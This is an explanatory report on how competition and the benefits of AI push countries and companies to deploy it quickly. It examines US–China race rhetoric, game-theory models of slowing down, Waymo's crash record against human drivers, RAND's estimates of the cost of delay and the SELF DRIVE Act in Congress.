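# Competitive incentives to deploy AI in healthcare and transport, and why they make slowing AI progress hard

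## Why countries and companies feel pressed to use AI quickly

Artificial intelligence (AI) drives taxis with no human at the wheel, reads medical scans and helps researchers look for new drugs. Companies and governments feel pressure to deploy such systems quickly for two reasons. The first is the good the systems may do. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, delaying their approval may lead to more road deaths. The second is competition, because a company or country that holds back may lose customers, investment and influence to one that does not.

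Both pressures bear on a larger dispute over whether to slow the improvement of the most capable AI models, which intensified in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, the head of the AI company Anthropic called for such a slowdown. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about slowing AI the next day, he said that the United States led China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country could not have a moratorium (a pause set by law or treaty) without losing its edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported Johnson's remark and cited Chinese experts who saw both the call for a slowdown and the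 opposition to a moratorium as attempts to contain China.

### The argument in steps

Behind remarks like these lies an argument with five steps:

1. AI could save lives and raise output in medicine and transport.
2. Delay therefore has a cost: the deaths, illness and lost income that earlier use would have prevented.
3. Whoever puts AI to use first may win the markets and set the standards.
4. So no country wants to slow down alone.
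5. So a joint slowdown is hard to reach, even if every country would be better off with one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Forecasts for the economy vary widely. The London policy institute Chatham House cites one of the most conservative, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which is a rise of about 0.5 per cent over ten years in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). Even a modest benefit gives countries and companies a reason to use AI quickly.

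Delaying a beneficial AI system does harm if the system works, but early users often cannot know whether it does. If a driving system in general use would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a year's delay would mean 1,000 deaths that it could have prevented. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scored well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so in testing it had relied on a diagnosis that a human had already made. The net harm from delay is the benefit early use would have brought minus the harm it would have caused, and nobody knows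 how large that second figure is for an untested system.

The American government says on its *AI Action Plan* website that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain "broad economic and security benefits". The plan's original text of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), called the benefits "economic and military". Driverless cars show one way an early lead could last. A better system can drive in harder conditions, and the data from that driving improve the system further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this loop, but they add that it took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before.

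The evidence on standards is weaker. The European Union legislated early, hoping others would copy its rules, but according to Chatham House they have not yet done so. This is consistent with the view that standards follow the market rather than legislation, but other governments may simply have disliked the rules.

Several governments have behaved as the fourth step predicts. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the requirements on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, citing competitiveness. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Both examples come from Chatham House, but they may not show that competition was the motive, because a minister who wants lighter rules for domestic reasons also has good reason to cite foreign rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence against the prediction. In 2024 alone, legislators in American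 states introduced some 700 AI-related bills and passed dozens, at the height of the talk about an arms race with China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes and then disputes the usual objection to a joint slowdown, that states might all be better off with a moratorium but each would gain by breaking it. Chatham House adds obstacles specific to the two leading powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so a treaty offers it little. China will not accept verification (checks that each party is keeping the agreement) if it lets outsiders examine confidential models and how its companies train them.

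### Using AI and building more capable AI

The five steps begin with the deployment of AI in hospitals and on roads, but the 2026 dispute is about slowing frontier AI. Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, such as carrying passengers or reading patients' scans. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Advocates of a slowdown want to deliberately reduce the rate at which those models become more capable. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. A government could slow the improvement of frontier models while licensing more driverless taxis, or ban the taxis without restricting frontier models.

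The argument that delaying medical and driving AI leads to deaths extends to frontier AI only if progress at the frontier is what brings the benefits in clinics and on roads. That premise needs its own support.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most uses in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and finance, and that the larger gains come from spreading it widely and fitting it into the way people already work. They think the first-mover advantage also lies in adoption, where China may be years ahead. It runs 18 fully automated port terminals, and 260 of its hospitals use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If they are right, a country that fears falling behind should worry more about adoption than about who trains the best model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani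 and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, and a more capable model does not shorten them unless someone also reforms the trials.

Those who link life-saving uses to faster frontier progress reply that current models cannot do the research that would produce the cures Amodei has in mind. There is separate evidence on whether life-saving uses need more capable general models. Others defend rapid frontier progress for reasons unrelated to healthcare or transport. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The assumption may be true, and if so, it would support racing even if AI never saved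 a patient. Benefits to hospitals are therefore the wrong evidence for a politician to cite in defence of the race.

Katzke and Futerman also think that states could restrict superintelligence projects without restricting other AI. An agreement covering all AI would probably fail, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems look almost the same from outside. A superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learn to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

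### Benefits that cross borders and benefits that do not

A second, independent distinction is between rival and non-rival benefits. A rival benefit is one that a country gains only at another's expense, and the usual example is market share. A life saved is non-rival. If a Chinese laboratory finds a cure for a cancer, American patients can take it too, perhaps some years late and at a price. But an American company cannot hold the world market for driverless taxis if a Chinese company has already won it, and the lost share is hard to win back once customers, suppliers and regulators have settled on the winner.

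Politicians tend to talk as though only the winner of the AI race will benefit. In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, Elgan (2026) quotes the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Elgan replies that advances in AI spread across the world wherever they originate, through openly published models, the movement of researchers, academic collaboration, the copying of a model's abilities from its outputs, and theft. Roussel and colleagues' model also allows for this, since a state that loses the race safely may still benefit from the winner's technology. This spread weakens the case for racing but doesn't eliminate it, because a military lead of even a year or two might matter a great deal.

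The two kinds of benefit are reasons to oppose different kinds of slowdown. A country that slows alone loses market share but can still import the cures that others find, so its main loss is rival. If all countries slow together, their market shares stay roughly where they were, and the loss is non-rival, because cures arrive later for everybody and no foreign laboratory fills the gap. "China will get ahead" is therefore an objection to slowing alone and has no force against a joint slowdown that both sides keep to. If frontier progress really does bring cures, "Patients will die waiting" is a stronger objection to a joint slowdown than to a lone one.

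A city can have reason to deploy AI even without a rival. If it keeps out driverless taxis that are safer than human drivers, it will have more crashes on its own streets, whatever Beijing or Phoenix does.

### Companies, states and countries

Competition occurs between companies, between states or cities within a country, and between countries. These levels can merge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games where players act out the development of advanced AI, describes races between companies alone, between companies backed by governments, and directly between countries.

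Companies have long competed by cutting safety, and regulation is a known remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation in the United States. Companies in such industries could leave others to pay for their accidents, and the race to cut safety ended once regulation made them bear the cost themselves. Among driverless car companies, Narayanan and Kapoor find that Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the field, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe Waymo's caution contributed to its success. This is a reasonable guess but hardly more, because the comparison covers only four companies. Any advantage from caution also depends on a regulator willing to revoke a licence.

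States and cities compete for investment, and this competition can do good. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that breakthroughs come from many independent experiments, and that this is why Silicon Valley outperformed the more hierarchical cluster of firms along Route 128 near Boston. But local interests do not always favour speed. Superville and Tang report that many American communities are trying to block the data centres that AI requires, amid worries about farmland, water and electricity bills. A national government can settle these disputes with a common rule, and the Trump administration has sought one that would stop states from regulating AI.

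*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the security dilemma, an idea from the study of international relations, to AI. In a security dilemma, a state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and no authority above them can enforce an agreement to stop. It is doubtful that AI deployment works this way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who leave military AI out of their analysis, argue that the accidents from careless deployment happen mostly at home, so a government gains little by allowing them. They compare nuclear weapons, which produced an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not.

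### Which game the countries are in

A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, makes the fifth step precise. Two countries each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how much each government values the outcome, with country A's figure first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, and higher numbers are better outcomes. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective action problem. In such problems, each party's incentives lead to a result that all of them like less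 than one they could reach together. A promise to slow does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

Suppose the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and only 2.5 by racing, so A slows. If B races, A still races. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by abandoning it, but the mutual race is also stable. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side races only because it fears the other will.

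Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better for A once *p* exceeds 0.8. In the original game, racing is better even when A is certain that B will slow. Katzke and Futerman, who hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, observe that the required confidence is always short of certainty and falls as the mutual race gets worse. If a mutual race is worth 1 to each side instead of 2, A needs a probability of only two thirds. Inspections of the rival's data centres could then be far from perfect and still give A enough confidence to slow.

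The reward for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5 because some of the winner's gains spread to other countries, or because the winner also risks disaster. Formal race models calculate how large these effects must be. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which concerns companies, notes that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is not always true.

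People who speak of races tend to forget the possibility that both sides are better off when both go fast. In any single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option get 2 each, while two who both choose the safe one get 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Mutual safety gives players more over the whole race only once the risk that builds up from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. If a driving system is safer than human drivers, rapid use everywhere may be the best outcome, in which case there is no collective action problem to solve.

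A government's actions are better evidence of which of these games it is in than its speeches, because a minister in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma will say that the rival is not going to stop. The best evidence is what the government does after a rival has visibly tightened its rules. In a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up to gain an advantage, while in a trust dilemma it can safely hold back too. The cases from transport, medicine and frontier AI policy include several such moments, and the game may not be the same in each.

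## Driverless-car safety in the United States and the cost of waiting

The claim that delay leads to more deaths is easiest to test on the roads. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare them with human drivers. Nearly all the American evidence is about Waymo, because its rivals publish few or no figures for the miles they drive.

### What Waymo reports

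Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
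|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The gains are largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and with pedestrians, where it had 7 against an expected 93. They are smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against an expected 169).

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so the researchers weight the benchmark towards the areas where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for them. They don't adjust the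 rates for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury. If human drivers leave some of those crashes unreported too, as Waymo thinks likely, the true reductions are somewhat larger than the table shows.

The 95 per cent figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual statistical allowance for chance, runs from a reduction of about 85 per cent, which is still a large improvement, to one of about 99 per cent. This range assumes that the benchmark is right.

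### An outside check

Waymo's own staff did most of this work, which is an obvious reason to doubt it. The company replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can reproduce the results from the data it posts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, provided a better answer in July 2026.

Operators have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident that operators reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo. They judged 159 of the 736 usable incidents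 from all companies to be reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Waymo had driven about 50 million such miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Its rate was therefore 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Its injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent), based on 14 Waymo crashes. In seven more Waymo crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would be about 72 per cent.

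The results for specific types of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but that comparison rests on only two Waymo crashes. They collided with cyclists three times, which is slightly above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's longer record is more encouraging, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists where 65 were expected, but the company did that analysis itself.

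The choice of human benchmark affects the results more than is apparent from the headline figures. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its cars drive and the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about three quarters lower than the human rate. For reportable crashes of all severities combined, it was only 35 per cent lower.

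The IIHS study is also less independent than it looks, since it takes its mileage from Waymo and its crash descriptions from the operators. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives a reason to be wary of those descriptions. Jang had a language model read the reports from every operator and compared its answers with the points of contact recorded in the same filings. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer, based on the operator's account, matched in only 7. Driverless cars still compared well with human drivers when Jang used the contact points alone. In the more severe rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that one struck them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

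### Roads, empty cars and sober drivers

Waymo chooses where to operate, and its cities get little snow. It has also driven few freeway miles. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Both analyses exclude freeways from the human figures, and Waymo's also adjusts for neighbourhood. Neither can adjust for speed limits or time of day, because nobody has the necessary figures for human mileage. The results therefore hold for the streets that Waymo uses, but are little evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

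Another difficulty is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash causes an injury, but they cannot explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and it reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that set them off.

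Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers them far too low a bar. An alert, sober driver is the better comparison for judging whether a robotaxi is as safe as it should be, but the harm from delay depends on who would have driven instead. The average driver is a fair first guess, though it may make Waymo look safer by comparison than it should, because many of its passengers would otherwise have hired a driver who was presumably sober. Waymo says that no public data exist on the crash rates of such drivers. It cites an insurance study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers of recent car models, and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers in general. The age of the car therefore explains very little of the difference, but how much sobriety explains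 is still unknown.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. In Austin, Waymo cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to fix the fault. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their experience running safety programmes at the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. The number of pedestrians injured by Waymo cars is 93 per cent below the benchmark, but this is only partly reassuring. Frequent errors of this kind should eventually raise the number of injuries, but children getting off a bus are a tiny fraction of the pedestrians a robotaxi meets, so a fault that endangers them in particular could persist for a long time without affecting the average. A good overall record is a reason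 to let the fleet operate, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unrepaired.

### Why deaths are hard to measure

Deaths matter most in the argument about delay, but the evidence on them is the weakest. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the time, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

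Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet with a clean record is at least as safe as people, *n* must be so large that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of matching that record:

(1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*), or roughly 3 / *F*

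In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human drivers. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night would need twelve and a half years, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. In early 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

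Waymo's 271.3 million miles are therefore almost exactly the distance required, but the calculation applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate count of them. It says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Its most serious category contains about three crashes, which would include any fatal ones except those for which it could not obtain the police report. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and with numbers this small, one crash more or less changes the result.

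RAND's distance is probably too strict for a city taxi fleet. It is based on deaths per mile on all roads, but a robotaxi is better judged by how often it is involved in a fatal crash, and one death often involves two or more vehicles. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers on roads other than freeways were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. The 50 million Waymo miles in their study included no fatal crash, but that distance is too short on either measure.

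Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer, because researchers would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026.

For now, the belief that robotaxis prevent deaths is a reasonable inference from the fall in serious injuries, since many of the same errors cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results lend the inference some support, but a company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than the product's record on the road.

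### RAND's case against waiting for perfection

A year after *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked what it would cost to keep driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares a permissive policy, which allows the cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, with strict policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one pair of scenarios:

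| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The permissive policy saves about 520,000 more lives than the strict one, even though people adopt the cars faster under the strict policy. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast the cars improve, how fast people buy them, how much more people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. The permissive policy saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. It also saved more in the short run under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, which quotes the report.

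This result comes mainly from the permissive policy's twenty-year head start. It also depends on an assumption that the cars improve as they are driven, so releasing them early makes them better sooner. In the permissive scenario, they are 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before anyone can buy one under the strict policy.

Events since then have weakened the assumption about learning. Waymo cut injury crashes by about 80 per cent without millions of private buyers; its fleet numbered only about 3,000 vehicles in early 2026, according to The Verge Today. A regulator who had required a 75 per cent reduction in injuries before wide release, but allowed small fleets on public roads, might now be satisfied with Waymo, after a delay of much less than twenty years. This favours a limited early release that grows as the evidence comes in, rather than a ban from the road, because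 Waymo learned on public streets, with paying passengers, from 2020 onwards.

Together, the two RAND studies also show that the permissive policy would be hard to apply, because someone must establish that a car is 10 per cent safer. If safety is measured by deaths, the method in *Driving to Safety* implies a test of about 22 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than a century at its early-2026 pace. Kalra herself asked how anyone could know that the cars had reached a given level of safety before they were widely used. Regulators can judge by injuries instead, but disagreements over benchmarks, like the one in San Francisco, can easily obscure a 10 per cent improvement.

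A public backlash could reverse RAND's result altogether. Kalra warned that a crash by even a relatively safe car might "grind the industry to a halt", possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all, and concluded that the best release date probably lies between the two policies. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the work.)

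Backlash has already ended some programmes. Teoh and colleagues attribute two of the closures to a single crash each. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But the industry did not stop, and Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024.

Waymo has since had incidents of its own. One of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, a member of the city's governing board urged California to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive,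 wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". He is right about the statistics, but regulators still have to deal with voters who watch the video. The industry also depends more on one company than it did in 2023. Waymo kept going when Cruise failed, but it is not obvious which company would carry on if Waymo failed.

### What a year's delay costs

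A simple formula gives the lives lost to a delay of one year:

lives lost = annual road deaths × share of miles that machines would have driven × reduction in risk

For the first term, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator, puts American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, over about 3,324 billion miles. Four million miles a week comes to 208 million a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.006 per cent. The reduction in deaths is unknown, and 80 per cent, close to the figure for injuries, is a reasonable guess:

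36,640 × 0.0000626 × 0.8 ≈ 1.8

Taking every Waymo off the road for a year would result in about two more deaths. Even with a perfect driving system the figure would be only 2.3, so uncertainty about how many deaths Waymo prevents hardly matters at this scale. Waymo also estimates that it prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. These harms are real, but far smaller than those usually cited in arguments about delay.

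The large estimates of lives lost to delay come from growth in driverless cars' share of miles. If that share rose by two percentage points a year to reach 80 per cent after 40 years, roughly as in RAND's permissive scenario, a delay that pushed the whole path back by a year would leave the share two points lower in each of those 40 years. At 2025 levels of road deaths, that would mean 586 more deaths a year and about 23,400 in total. The total equals the number of lives saved in one year at the final share, whatever the shape of the path, because a one-year delay removes one year at that share.

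A one-year delay causes far fewer additional deaths if companies can catch up afterward. If the two-point gap closes evenly over five years, the total is about 1,760. If the delay only suspends today's fleet and later growth proceeds as planned, the total is two. The estimate therefore ranges from two deaths to more than twenty thousand, depending almost entirely on whether the delay holds back later expansion.

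Even the high figure could be too high, for several reasons. It assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, but some passengers would have taken a bus, and the cars also travel empty between trips. Teoh and colleagues note that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. At an 80 per cent reduction in risk, five robotaxi miles are about as dangerous as one mile driven by a person, so the fleet prevents crashes overall as long as more than a fifth of its miles replace human driving. Ordinary driving is also getting safer. Annual road deaths fell by 15 per cent between 2021 and 2025, when robotaxis drove far too little to have contributed much, and every further fall reduces the harm from delay in proportion. Most importantly, the growth of robotaxis to 80 per cent of driving is an assumption. Six years after Waymo opened its service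 to the public in Phoenix, its share would have to grow more than three-hundredfold to reach the two per cent that the example assumes for the first year.

The effect of a delay also depends on who imposes it. If Boston keeps robotaxis out for a year, Waymo can send the cars to another city, so Boston loses the benefit but the national benefit may barely change. A national cap on fleet size could slow growth everywhere, and the higher estimates would then be relevant. But the cap would also apply to companies that publish no mileage, and it is unknown whether their cars reduce risk or increase it.

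## The driverless-car bill in the US Congress and the argument from China

In the United States, state governments decide whether a robotaxi may carry passengers. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, sets the standards vehicles must meet to be sold, and many of those standards are written for vehicles with a human driver. Since 2017, members of Congress have tried to pass a single national law for driverless cars, and they have increasingly defended it as a way to beat China. None of their bills has become law, although few people in the debate dispute that China is a serious competitor.

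### From the 2017 bill to the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The first attempt to pass a driverless-car bill met almost no opposition in the House of Representatives. Fortune's *Congress Just Pushed a Federal Self-Driving Car Law Closer to a Vote* (2017) reports that a subcommittee approved a draft in July 2017 that would have let carmakers deploy up to 100,000 self-driving vehicles without meeting existing safety standards, and would have barred states from setting their own rules for driverless cars. Eight days later the full Energy and Commerce Committee passed a modified version 54 to 0, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017). The House approved the bill that September, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Republican Bob Latta of Ohio and Democrat Debbie Dingell of Michigan, both from carmaking states, introduced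 similar bills in 2020 and 2021, but these also failed, according to Smart Cities Dive.

In January 2026 Latta and Dingell released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. It would require each manufacturer to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that its driving system is safe. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case would have to cover, among other things, how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it comes to a safe stop when something goes wrong. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a federal standard.

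The manufacturer would certify its own safety case and hand it over only on request. NHTSA would not have to approve it before the cars went into service. American law already treats ordinary cars this way, but the standards for ordinary cars set measurable tests. The draft asked that a system respond "appropriately" to hazards that are "likely" to be present, and Sidley points out that a manufacturer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about what those words require. The draft did not require NHTSA to set a maximum crash rate for these systems.

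One provision of the bill would make such a comparison much easier by requiring manufacturers, for at least five years, to report the miles their systems drive every quarter, along with serious crashes. Outsiders could then judge Waymo's rivals as well.

The bill would also let companies build cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, according to a memorandum for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). NHTSA can already exempt vehicles from its standards, but an exemption for full commercial use can cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year. A separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would have raised the limit to 90,000, about thirty times Waymo's fleet in early 2026. This would have helped companies that design vehicles with no place for a driver, but it would have mattered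 little to that fleet, because its cars are adapted from ordinary models and still have steering wheels. The committee's memorandum on Guthrie's bill, introduced in February, mentions "significant reforms" to exemptions but gives no number.

### Cruise and the federal override

The most disputed part of the SELF DRIVE Act is preemption, its federal override of state and local law. Under the January draft, no state or city could prohibit a manufacturer with a safety case from making, selling or importing a driverless vehicle, or introducing it into interstate commerce. California's treatment of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why this matters.

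On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Less than three months earlier, another California agency had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

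California therefore brought down one of the two leading American robotaxi companies without the agreement of the federal government or any other state. Its officials acted three months after a House subcommittee held a hearing on driverless cars with "Beating China" in its title, so whatever they thought about the race with China, it did not stop them.

The override might not have prevented the suspension. Sidley notes that the draft covers the manufacture, sale and introduction of vehicles, so it may leave states free to regulate vehicles already in use, including by revoking an operating licence. It is less clear whether California could have refused Cruise a permit in the first place, or whether a state that requires a human behind the wheel could keep that rule. At the Senate hearing in February, Cantwell (2026), the senior Democrat there, quoted Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor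 at the University of South Carolina, who said he had read many versions of the override and found its effect, and even its intent, unclear every time (*Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*).

The reporting rules could matter as much as the licensing rules. The draft would stop states from requiring crash reports that a new federal database already covered. State officials could use the database, but the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that manufacturers would have to report less than they now report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise partly over what the company had told the state about the crash. A state that could still suspend a company but received less information might not learn in time that a suspension was needed.

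The override would also leave more of the oversight to NHTSA, which has shrunk. Cantwell said the agency had lost a quarter of its employees, its automation office had at one point been down to four people, and it had opened 41 per cent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. Her figures are a good reason for states to hesitate before giving up their own powers, though they don't prove that the agency would miss another case like Cruise's.

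### Waymo and Tesla's case before the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee announced its hearing of 4 February 2026 as part of a "race with China", and both companies that testified also raised competition with China. In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, said that Chinese companies run the largest driverless fleets after Waymo's, receive heavy state support and are expanding into Europe, the Middle East and Asia. He argued that fragmented state rules slow American investment and that, without a national law, Chinese companies will set the standards for the rest of the world. He valued the industry at a trillion dollars.

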